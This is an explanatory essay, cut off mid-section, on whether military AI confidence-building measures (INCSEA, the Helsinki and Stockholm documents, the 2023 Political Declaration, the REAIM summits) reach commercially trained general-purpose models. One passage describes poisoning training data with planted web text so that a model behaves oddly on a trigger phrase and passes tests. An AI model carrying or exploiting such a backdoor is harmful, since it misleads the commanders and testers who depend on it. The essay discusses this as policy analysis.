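# Military AI confidence measures and whether they reach general-purpose models

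## Confidence-building measures, military AI and models built by firms

A confidence-building measure is a step states take to reduce mistrust and misjudgement between them without limiting their weapons. A government might notify its neighbours of an exercise, exchange information about its forces, or keep a hotline to a rival government. The practice took shape in the Cold War. Since 2023 governments have tried to extend it to military artificial intelligence (AI) through a US-led Political Declaration, a series of international summits, resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly and a few bilateral statements. These efforts mostly concern what armed forces do. But private firms train the most capable AI models for general use, and armed forces adopt them afterwards. It is unclear whether promises between states reach these models.

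### Ships, exercises and observers

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), borrows the scholar Marie-France Desjardins's division of confidence-building measures into four kinds. States can share information, admit inspectors and observers, agree on "rules of the road" for forces that meet, or limit the readiness and operations of those forces. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish these measures from arms control, in which states agree not to develop, field or use some weapon. Confidence-building has a more modest aim. When Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, both accepted that war might still come, but they wanted to prevent one that nobody had decided to start.

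In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into one another, and aircraft of the two sides flew close by and made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. According to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collision, keep out of the other side's formations and use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre close together. Crews may not shine lights onto the other side's bridge or simulate attacks. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) gives the wording on simulated attacks, which covers aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes. Each navy gives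 notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information on incidents through naval attachés, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. It does not cover the size or armament of either fleet.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) seems to have worked. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was an interested party, but the U.S. and Russian navies also kept holding the agreement's annual meeting long after the Soviet Union dissolved. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) reports one in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017.

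On land, states worried that a neighbour might mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion. *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which 35 states adopted at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), called for a state planning a manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops to notify all the others at least 21 days ahead. The notice would give the purpose, the type and strength of the forces, the area and the expected dates. Hosts could decide whether to invite observers, how many, and on what conditions. The scheme relied on goodwill, and compliance over the following decade ranged from spotty to non-existent, according to *Europe Security Pact Approved*, a Los Angeles Times news report on the talks that replaced the scheme.

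The replacement was much stricter. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* sets out the measures that the same 35 states accepted in September 1986. The required notice for exercises rose to 42 days, and the threshold for giving it fell to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The host had to invite observers from every participating state to exercises of more than 17,000 troops. States exchanged yearly forecasts of their exercises, and could not hold one of more than 75,000 troops unless they had forecast it two years before. Any state could request an inspection by ground or air, and the host had no right to refuse. The Stockholm measures covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals, whereas the Helsinki measures had covered it only to a depth of 250 kilometres from its European borders.

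Stockholm, like Helsinki eleven years earlier, was a political commitment and not a treaty, but it let neighbouring states check compliance more fully.

### What these measures took for granted

These measures all concerned things that states owned. Warner and Gorshkov could promise how warships would behave because their navies owned the ships, and a captain who broke the rules answered to the government that had made the promise. Private property was involved only marginally. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to protect nonmilitary ships, but it placed the duty on the two navies, not on shipowners.

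Others could also check whether the promise was kept. A captain knows when a searchlight hits the bridge. A force of 13,000 troops with its tanks has to leave barracks and travel, and the Stockholm rules allowed inspectors to go and look. Intentions can't be seen, so a notification had to give an exercise's purpose and dates, which let neighbours compare the announcement with the event.

The forces that the measures covered also changed slowly, so it mattered less that the rules did too. A threshold in troops and tanks made as much sense in 1986 as in 1975. But efforts to modernise the Vienna Document, the later version of the European measures, were deadlocked for 11 years until the 2011 edition, according to *Vienna Document 2011* from the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference. Russia and members of NATO each argued that new technology required an update, but never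 at the same time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. The assumption of slow change was therefore under strain well before anybody worried about AI. The naval rules may have aged better because they govern conduct in general terms instead of setting fixed distances, an American preference that the Soviet side accepted, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A rule against simulated attacks does not need recalculating when missiles fly further.

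### Early proposals for military AI

By 2020 a few scholars were asking whether Cold War confidence-building measures could work for AI. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) thought these measures offered one model, but doubted they would succeed unless adapted to present conditions. They argued that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until it has been used in combat, and that talking to one another may help them learn this faster.

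Horowitz and Scharre followed a few months later with a long list of measures, offered as ideas to examine rather than recommendations. Some would take little effort, such as statements of principle, a code of conduct, meetings between academics, and talks between militaries. Others concern testing. Each side may rush unproven systems into service for fear that the other will do so first, so leaders could publicly stress the importance of testing, militaries could publish how they test without giving away technical details, and states could work out common standards. For nuclear weapons, Horowitz and Scharre consider an agreement to keep humans in control of every launch decision, and another to put a crew aboard any recoverable vehicle carrying them.

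The proposal closest to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", a set of rules for how drones and other autonomous craft behave when they meet foreign forces. Horowitz and Scharre recognize that outsiders cannot read a drone's code, but a foreign crew can watch what the drone does and judge whether it keeps to the rules. They also discuss markings, such as lights or radio signals, that would show how autonomous a craft is. These are weaker evidence because, unlike the shape of a tank, a marking is a signal that a military chooses to send and could fake.

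The CNAS paper acknowledges drawbacks. If openness about testing works, an adversary may end up with more reliable AI weapons, and a government has to decide whether it would rather face reliable weapons or accident-prone ones. The record of confidence-building outside the Cold War is also not especially encouraging. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. India and China had measures for their disputed border and still clashed there in 2020, although the paper credits norms from earlier agreements with keeping firearms mostly out of the fighting, which probably saved lives.

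Ioana Puscas of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote a framing paper on confidence-building measures for AI in 2022. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) then set out the risks as groundwork for such measures. Progress since has been slow. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a UNIDIR road map co-written by Puscas, still recommended that states develop practical measures, both through the United Nations and regionally.

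Most of the early proposals are about systems that a military fields for a particular purpose and can test against that purpose, such as drones or warning systems. Horowitz and Scharre did call AI a general-purpose technology, comparable to computers or the internal combustion engine, and one item on their list, shared civilian research on AI safety, extends beyond armed forces. But the failures they described were of systems that became unreliable outside "the narrow context of their design", which the models that firms now sell do not have.

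### From a developer to a headquarters

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained for many uses rather than a single task. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by the AI firm OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, uses the related term "foundation model" for a model trained on vast amounts of data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They often do this by fine-tuning, a further and much smaller round of training. OpenAI made the 2023 version of ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

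Even the firm that trains a general-purpose model does not fully know what it can do when training ends. Some abilities are discovered only when people test the model and try to make it misbehave. The model is also not a weapon in any ordinary sense. Citing Puscas's framing paper, Shoker and colleagues describe AI as an "enabling technology", and they note that negotiations under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons left out many uses of AI that could influence a conflict, including text generation. They add that most developers are not governments, so measures for these models would need to involve firms.

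A model usually reaches an armed force from such a firm in several steps, though real cases skip some of them. The developer first trains the model for a very broad set of customers, picking the data, deciding how much computing power to use, and shaping what the model will do and refuse to do. It then releases the model to the public, either by selling access over the internet or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A government version may follow, which is much the same model on servers cleared for official or secret data, sometimes with further training or altered refusals. Its contract sets terms of use, the conditions on what the customer may do with the model.

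An integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a military system, then connects it to the customer's maps, reports and other software. Shoker and colleagues cite two early products of this kind, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform and Scale AI's Donovan, which Scale advertised in 2023 as a decision-making aid for defence. Finally, staff officers at a headquarters use the product, for example to summarise intelligence reports or compare possible courses of action.

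An armed force that orders a new tank sets its requirements before the designers start. With a general-purpose model, it normally has no influence until it negotiates a contract for the government version, after the main training run is over. It can still negotiate where the model runs, what extra training it gets, what the terms of use permit and which tests it must pass, but it cannot change the data used in the main training run and may never learn what that data was. A ministry could get involved earlier by paying for a model of its own. A government can also regulate developers, though its army has no such power. If a developer has published the weights, the armed force may be able to download the model without any negotiation, and its influence begins when its own engineers or an integrator start to adapt the copy.

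None of the three assumptions behind the Cold War measures holds comfortably for these models. A firm owns the model, or has given it away. The firm may replace it within months, while the European states once needed eleven years to update a document about exercises. Observation is perhaps the hardest of the three. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, argues that stability depends on telling military from civilian uses and offensive from defensive ones, and that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of its owner's plans. The autonomous incidents agreement avoided this problem by relying on outward behaviour, which works for a drone over the South China Sea but not for a model in a headquarters, where a foreign observer sees at most the commander's order and cannot tell whether a model drafted it.

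### Four questions

Whether a measure reaches general-purpose models depends on whom it binds, what it covers, at what stage it applies, and what another state learns from it. The answers are clear for the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which binds two navies, covers the conduct of their ships and aircraft, and applies when those are in use. Each side learns whether the other is complying because its own forces are present.

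A promise about how commanders use an AI system binds the armed force at the last step but doesn't constrain the developer at any earlier one, and a developer's promise about training may not bind any soldier. The scope of a measure can also be unclear, because the same model can be part of both a targeting tool and a payroll program. A measure that covers "military AI" might apply to the model, the product built around it or only some of its uses. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, argue that norms should cover the entire chain from production through proliferation and deployment to use. That is a sensible aim, but different parties control different parts of the chain, and states can speak directly for only some of them.

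Another state learns much more if it can check that a promise is being kept than if it only hears that the promise exists. Helsinki mostly provided promises, and Stockholm added ways to check them. Sweijs and Romansky list verifiability among the conditions that help a norm take hold. They name secrecy as an obstacle to verification in military AI, though they think a mix of technical and social measures might get around it. With a commercial model, the firm's secrecy is an obstacle as well as the armed force's.

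## The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI

The United States wrote the Political Declaration and then asked other governments to endorse it. The Declaration is not legally binding, but states that endorse it publicly commit to ten measures to apply when their armed forces develop, deploy or use AI. It covers all military AI, not only weapons, so its commitments might apply to a model bought from a company.

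### From twelve points to ten

American officials unveiled a draft of the declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first REAIM summit, a conference in The Hague on responsible military AI. The announcement probably surprised the summit's organisers, according to the European Leadership Network's *What does global military AI governance need*. Most of the content was not new. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, traces the approach to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and the five ethical principles for AI that it adopted in 2020. NATO had since adopted very similar principles.

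At first, no state other than the United States publicly signed the draft, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). An official of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". In *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), experts at the Arms Control Association welcomed the draft as a positive signal but thought it an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons.

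The draft had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced almost word for word. The version that the United States released in November 2023 has ten measures. The drafters moved a point about continuing discussions into the pledges that follow the measures. They removed a point that would have had states keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made that commitment in a 2022 working paper, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025).

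Palayer and Bruun (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that some governments thought the nuclear clause legitimised nuclear weapons and were reluctant to endorse a text that contained it. Dropping the clause helped to win support, but it was a fairly serious loss because no other point in the draft reserved a particular decision for people. The word "informing" also extended it to some headquarters work. Under the clause, a staff that used a language model to summarise missile warnings for a nuclear commander would have had to ask whether a human still controlled that step, which the final text does not require.

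The other changes are smaller, though several matter for commercial models. The draft called on states to publish their principles for military AI, while the final version only calls on them to adopt and implement principles. The drafters cut a commitment to discuss how the practices should apply to exports, and removed a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the measure on care. They also cut a suggestion that states might borrow safeguards from AI "not intended for military use", which was the draft's only reference to civilian practice. The draft called for auditable data sources and design procedures without naming an auditor, but the final text names the state's own "relevant defense personnel".

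### The ten measures and the pledges

The nearest thing to a drafter's explanation comes from Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, worked on the text, and Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the U.S. Army's top lawyer, did not. In plain words, and with some help from their commentary, the measures in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* come to this:

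- A. Armed forces should adopt the principles and put them into practice, so that the matter doesn't end with a diplomatic endorsement.
- B. States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to make sure that they use military AI lawfully. They should also consider how AI could help to protect civilians.
- C. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI whose applications have high consequences. The commentary's example is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires senior reviews of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.
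- D. States should try to minimise unintended bias. The word "unintended" is there because an armed force may want some bias, for instance a promotion tool that favours air-defence officers when it is short of them.
- E. The people who develop, deploy and use military AI should take appropriate care.
- F. A state's defence personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system.
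- G. Anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, should have enough training to know what it can and cannot do, and to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.
- H. Every system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and its makers should design and engineer it for them.
- I. States should test systems rigorously within those uses and throughout their lives. If a system keeps learning or updating, they should monitor whether critical safety features have degraded.
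- J. States should have safeguards against failure, such as ways to detect unintended consequences and to switch a system off.

Endorsing states also make six pledges. They will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation, and support other efforts towards responsible and lawful use. They will keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add to them, and promote them to the rest of the world. Only the pledge to release information gives outsiders any view of what an armed force is doing, and each state decides for itself what is appropriate to release.

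### Endorsements, meetings and a suspension

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Less than two weeks later, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed the United States and 45 others. The total reached 47 later that month, according to Pentagon news carried on Joint Base San Antonio's website, and 51 in January 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024). By March 2024 it was 54. Palayer and Bruun report that the State Department's list had 58 endorsing states at the end of December 2024, the latest count that can be traced to the official list.

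Secondary reports often differ by one in their counts of endorsing states because some include the United States and others count only the states that joined it. The Declaration is also easy to confuse with the call to action that 57 governments, including China's, supported at the same summit in The Hague. China did not endorse the Declaration. Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* that China was conspicuously absent from the first large group of endorsers the State Department announced. Russia was also absent. Israel did not support the call to action but later endorsed the Declaration, as did Ukraine, Panama, Ethiopia and New Zealand. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024) traced these later additions through archived copies of the official page.

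The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of the 54 endorsing states sent delegations and 14 other countries sent observers. The endorsing states set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered the measures on defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J). Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered care, auditable documentation and training (E, F and G). Austria led the group on oversight, which covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias (B, C and D).

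This was a reasonable way to divide the work, but it was awkward for commercial models. One group discussed how to test a system, and another discussed whether anyone on the military side could see how it was made. The two questions are linked because how much testing an armed force needs to do on a purchased model depends a good deal on how much the developer will tell it.

Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of its online Responsible AI Toolkit, took delegates through the toolkit and answered questions. Breaking Defense had reported before the meeting that the United States planned a plenary every year, each hosted by a different endorsing state, with smaller workshops, exchanges and wargames in between. In October 2024, supporters of the Declaration held an event at the United Nations. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible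 Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* advertised it as a chance to see how endorsing states were putting principles into action.

Just Security's mid-2026 article *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States has since suspended its efforts on the Declaration, but gives neither a date nor a reason. The suspension fits a wider withdrawal, in which the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in October 2025 and stayed away from the Geneva talks that followed in June 2026. Existing endorsements still stand, and other states could in principle continue the Declaration's meetings, but the pledge to keep talking relied heavily on the United States as their organiser.

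In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered that Directive 3000.09, the model for measure C, be updated within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by Xinhua's 谭 (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The Post also reported that American and Russian diplomats at UN talks that month had pushed to delete several passages from a text on lethal autonomous weapons, including a requirement that such systems work predictably and reliably. A revised directive might well keep the senior reviews, but for now a foreign government can't be sure that the best-known example of the Declaration in practice will survive.

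### A model that summarises intelligence

Suppose an army headquarters adopts a commercial language model to summarise intelligence. An integrator has installed the model on a classified server and connected it to the headquarters' files. Every night the tool condenses a few hundred reports from patrols, drone crews and radio intercepts into two pages for the morning briefing. The likely failures are mundane. For example, a patrol reports that the trucks near a bridge may belong to the enemy, and the summary leaves out the "may". Or the summary omits a later report that the trucks have gone.

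The Declaration covers this tool. According to Steene and Jenks, the phrase "military AI capabilities" refers to more than weapons and includes decision support, the fusion of intelligence data, and even payroll.

An army can meet five of the measures largely by itself, because they concern its own people and procedures. It can adopt the principles (A). Its lawyers can review how officers may use the summaries, and might forbid anyone to nominate a target from a summary alone (B). Analysts can check important sentences against the original reports (E), and trainers can show them how such a model tends to go wrong (G). The army can also provide senior oversight (C) if it decides that the tool counts as high-consequence. A summary that omits a "may" can contribute to a decision to strike the bridge, but the classification isn't obvious because summarising looks like clerical work. Even with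 senior oversight, a general can oversee what the integrator does but not the developer's main training run.

The measures on defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J) apply only once the army has chosen the model or is negotiating for it, because before then there is no military use to define and nothing to switch off. The headquarters can then write down what the tool is for. Testers can give it old reports whose contents they know and compare its summaries with what a good analyst would have written. Staff can easily turn the tool off, provided they still know how to write the briefing without it.

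Detection is the harder part of measure J, because a wrong summary reads as smoothly as a right one. In measure I, the passage on systems that keep learning or updating seems to be written for machines that change in the field, whereas a language model of this kind usually stays fixed until somebody replaces it. The developer may replace it often, and each new version could drop a different "may" from its summaries. An army that runs the model on its own server can keep the old version until it has tested the new one. If it buys access over a network, it needs a contract that lets it do the same.

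The remaining two measures, on bias (D) and on auditable development, depend on knowledge that the developer has and the army may not. For example, the model might give less weight to reports in clumsy English, or treat sources from one region as less credible. Testers can check for this by changing the language or place names in a report and seeing whether the summary changes. But they will find only the biases they think of, and the causes lie in data and training choices that they have probably never seen.

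Measure F is the most difficult. The army can document the integrator's work, including any further training and the standing instructions that the model receives with each batch of reports. It can't document the underlying model's data sources and design procedures unless the developer agrees to share them, and the developer may regard them as trade secrets. Published weights don't solve this, because they don't show what text the developer trained the model on.

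Measure F can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, an army should not use a model unless its own personnel can audit how the developer made it. On a looser one, the "military AI capability" is the summarising tool, its development began when the integrator started work, and everything earlier is a purchased component. Steene and Jenks do not settle the question. They explain that F gives no right of audit to people outside a state's defence establishment, which will reassure armies worried about foreign inspectors, but they do not discuss a private developer that refuses to let the army audit its work. Most headquarters would presumably choose the looser reading, since the strict one would rule out many commercial models. The audit would then exclude the model, which is the part the army understands least.

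### One phrase and a model with many uses

Steene and Jenks give a sensible reason for requiring "explicit, well-defined uses". A vaguer use makes a system more likely to do something nobody intended, and harder to test. Engineers building software to recognise one type of radar signal can write down its use before they start and collect test data to match.

Under the second half of measure H, makers should design a system for its intended functions. A general-purpose model that a headquarters wants for summarising intelligence was not designed for that function. A tool built on the model can still meet this standard, because an integrator can design it for an explicit and fairly well-defined use, such as summarising patrol, drone and intercept reports for the morning briefing.

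Unlike a radar classifier, which can do little beyond its intended use, the summariser can do nearly everything the underlying model can unless somebody restricts it. If it has a text box, an analyst can ask it which road the trucks are likely to take and where to hit them. It will probably produce an answer, and no test of its summaries will have shown whether that answer is any good. The integrator could remove the text box, but the army may have bought a general-purpose model precisely so that officers could ask it questions.

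The army might instead define the use more broadly, as "support to staff work". That definition is explicit in the sense that it is written down, but no tester could say when testing was complete. Or the army might list 30 separate uses and test each one. This would be more honest but much more expensive, and the list would be out of date as soon as an officer found another use.

American officials knew about these models when they met the other endorsers. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, told Breaking Defense that defining a system's mission sounds basic but is easy to get wrong. Her example was the lawyers whom courts had fined for submitting ChatGPT-written briefs that cited invented cases. It is a good warning, though perhaps not for measure H, because the lawyers had a well-defined use for the model, which was writing a legal brief. The model was unreliable at that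 task, and they didn't check its work. Testing (I) and appropriate care (E) address that failure, and a clearer statement of purpose would have done little to prevent it.

So the phrase works better as a limit on how a headquarters may use a model than as a description of the model. It still has some value because someone has to write down what the tool is for, which gives testers and lawyers a standard to hold the staff to. But how well the limit holds depends on the software and discipline used to enforce it.

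### Governing the use or the technology

The Declaration mostly governs what armed forces do with AI rather than the underlying technology. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy documents, classes the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) as applying primarily to government, not the private sector.

There is a strong case for applying the rules to military use rather than to the model. Armies have chains of command, and the law of armed conflict already applies to the people in them. An officer who orders a strike is responsible for it, whether a person or a model wrote the summary the officer read that morning. If a state shifted its rules onto the model, the officer might be tempted to shift the blame there too. An army can also enforce a rule about use almost immediately, by order, without any firm's consent.

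Rules on the technology would also affect people outside the military. A hospital and an army headquarters may use the same model, and a restriction on training it would affect both, along with the researchers who study it. American diplomats took care to keep civilian and military AI separate. When the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on civilian AI in March 2024, a senior official told reporters that leaving out military uses had been "a purposeful choice". Rules about use may also last longer, as those of the Incidents at Sea Agreement did, because a rule written in 2023 about that year's models would have quickly become obsolete.

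Governments also acted out of self-interest. A text about responsible use suited the United States, which wanted guardrails that would let it develop and use military AI, and opposed a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

The main reply is that a developer fixes some risks during training, before any commander has a use to govern. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on foundation models in military intelligence and targeting, gives two examples. Developers train commercial models partly on personal information that they have been unable or unwilling to remove, so an army that adopts a model also takes on that information. Commercial models also give an adversary more ways to attack the military systems that depend on them. Someone might plant text on public websites in the hope that a developer will collect it for training, and so teach the model to behave oddly whenever a certain phrase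 appears. The summariser would then pass every test that did not include the phrase, and its users could take all the care that measures E and G require without detecting the problem.

This weakens the argument from command responsibility. Holding officers responsible is supposed to make them careful, but care is of little help against a fault that neither they nor the army's testers can find. The people who could have prevented the failure work for a different organisation.

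However, the reply covers fewer cases than it seems to. The dropped "may" is also a product of training in some sense, but the army can catch it with its own old reports, which the developer has never seen. Governing how a summarising tool is used is probably right for most everyday errors, but it is not enough for planted text or personal data, because the useful evidence is in the developer's records.

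The Declaration does address development. Its measures are supposed to apply "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle", and measures F, H and I would all be relevant to a system built from scratch for an army. With a commercial model, a state could refuse to buy without seeing the developer's records, or it could regulate developers. The Declaration allows both, but no measure clearly requires either.

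### Confidence without exchange or inspection

The Declaration counts as a confidence-building measure under the broad list in a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, which included statements of principle among possible measures. Horowitz later promoted the Declaration as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. DefenseScoop reported that he told an audience in January 2024 that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects". Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the Declaration could become a practical path towards binding agreement on how states develop, test and deploy military AI. She called it "incredibly significant" in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, but that was in 2023, when the United States was still recruiting endorsers.

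The Declaration hardly qualifies as a confidence-building measure by Cold War standards. Endorsing states don't have to notify anyone, exchange data or admit an inspector. Even the Helsinki scheme had governments tell their neighbours the date and place of a major exercise and the strength of the forces involved, whereas a state can comply fully with the Declaration by sharing only the information it considers appropriate. The text might have been a little better if the drafters had kept the word "publish".

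The declaration's membership is another weakness. Confidence measures are meant for governments that mistrust each other, but China and Russia, the two that the United States had most reason to reassure, never joined. Paul Robards, an Australian defence official, told DefenseScoop that signing up was part of his country's commitment to building trust with "our partners and allies". Such trust is worth having, and the March 2024 meeting, where officials compared problems and procedures, probably helped build it. But the officials met behind closed doors, which Stewart regarded as one of the attractions.

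An outsider could learn more from documents the Pentagon has put online, such as its Responsible AI Toolkit and Directive 3000.09. Both describe procedures that US defence personnel are supposed to follow, but neither is evidence that a particular headquarters followed them for a particular model. If the army with the summarising tool belonged to an endorsing state, a foreign government could not learn from the Declaration that the tool existed, which firm had trained the model, or whether anyone had tested it.

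## The REAIM summits, 2023 to 2026

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have aimed at a wider audience than the Political Declaration. The Netherlands and South Korea started them in The Hague in February 2023. Seoul hosted the second summit in September 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, hosted the third in February 2026. Each produced a short, non-binding text addressed to companies and universities as well as states. These texts therefore seem more likely than other international measures on military AI to reach the firms that train general-purpose models.

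### Three texts

The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) is mostly a list of acknowledgements. Its supporters accept that they cannot foresee all the effects of military AI, that adopting it late may put an army at a disadvantage, and that adopting it before enough testing may cause accidental harm. Their requests are mild and come near the end. They ask states to draw up national strategies and principles and to learn from one another, and researchers to study how soldiers work with machines. They ask companies to support responsible use and share their good practices, as far as national security and trade secrets allow.

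The Blueprint for Action from REAIM (2024) is more specific about the dangers, but not much more specific about remedies. It names five uses that may deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. On testing, its supporters commit only to further discussion of protocols. Its boldest passage calls for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. American drafters had removed almost the same clause from the Political Declaration ten months earlier, but the United States still endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul.

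Pathways to Action, the text that REAIM produced in A Coruña, does not mention nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, found the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That is probably right about a binding agreement, which the summits' expert commission had recommended, but it explains less well why the text also dropped the softer wording on nuclear weapons from the Seoul summit.

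In other respects Pathways is the most practical of the three. It recommends that military personnel help develop and test systems, that operators have a structured training period before using a system in operations, and that each government name a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Its recommendations vary in strength. States are to "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but only to "consider" risk assessments before deployment and "promote" robust testing. Even so, the paragraph on testing goes further than anything in the Blueprint, because it recommends writing test requirements into procurement, where suppliers would have to meet them.

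### Who endorsed them

| Summit | Endorsing states, first count | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | more than 60 | 57 or 58 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | about 60 | 61 to 63 | endorsed | did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | 45 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

The first count of signatories at The Hague was probably too high. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported more than 60 on the day, and the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), gave the same number in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gave 57. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of a Global Commission that the Dutch government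 launched at the summit, gives 58. It is safe to say that there were more than 50 signatories.

Representatives of 96 governments attended the Seoul summit, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded 61 supporters of the Blueprint, and GC REAIM later counted 63. Support fell at A Coruña, where only 35 of the 85 states present had signed by the close on 5 February 2026, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. The total had reached 40 when RSIS published its commentary three weeks later. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names, less than three-quarters of the Seoul total. It includes Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not India, Israel, Poland or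 the three Baltic states.

The United States and China both signed in 2023, although neither treated REAIM as its preferred forum. Reuters noted that the United States put forward its own framework at the summit, the draft Political Declaration, and that China recommended working through the United Nations. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reported that China was among the states that declined to support the Blueprint in 2024. Neither the United States nor China signed in 2026.

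Neither government seems to have publicly explained its refusal. China may have refused because it prefers the UN, but it had the same preference when it signed in 2023. The United States had already voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI, so its refusal looks more like a general policy than an objection to a particular paragraph of Pathways.

More is known about why other states held back. Delegates told Reuters, in the story Dawn carried, that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves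 while an adversary does not. All three explanations are plausible. Afina's is the most discouraging for anyone who hopes these texts will become more exact with each summit.

The organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague, according to TechSpot. A year into the invasion of Ukraine, Russian support for a text on responsible warfare would have been hard to take seriously. But Russia could object, with some reason, that a forum whose hosts choose the guests can't set standards for everyone, and that the United Nations already exists for that purpose. The Helsinki and Stockholm measures worked as far as they did because the Soviet Union took part. Ukraine did not attend the Hague summit either, though it has since endorsed Pathways.

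### What the texts ask of developers

The terms "general-purpose" and "dual-use" appear in none of the three texts. Several passages still bear on commercial models.

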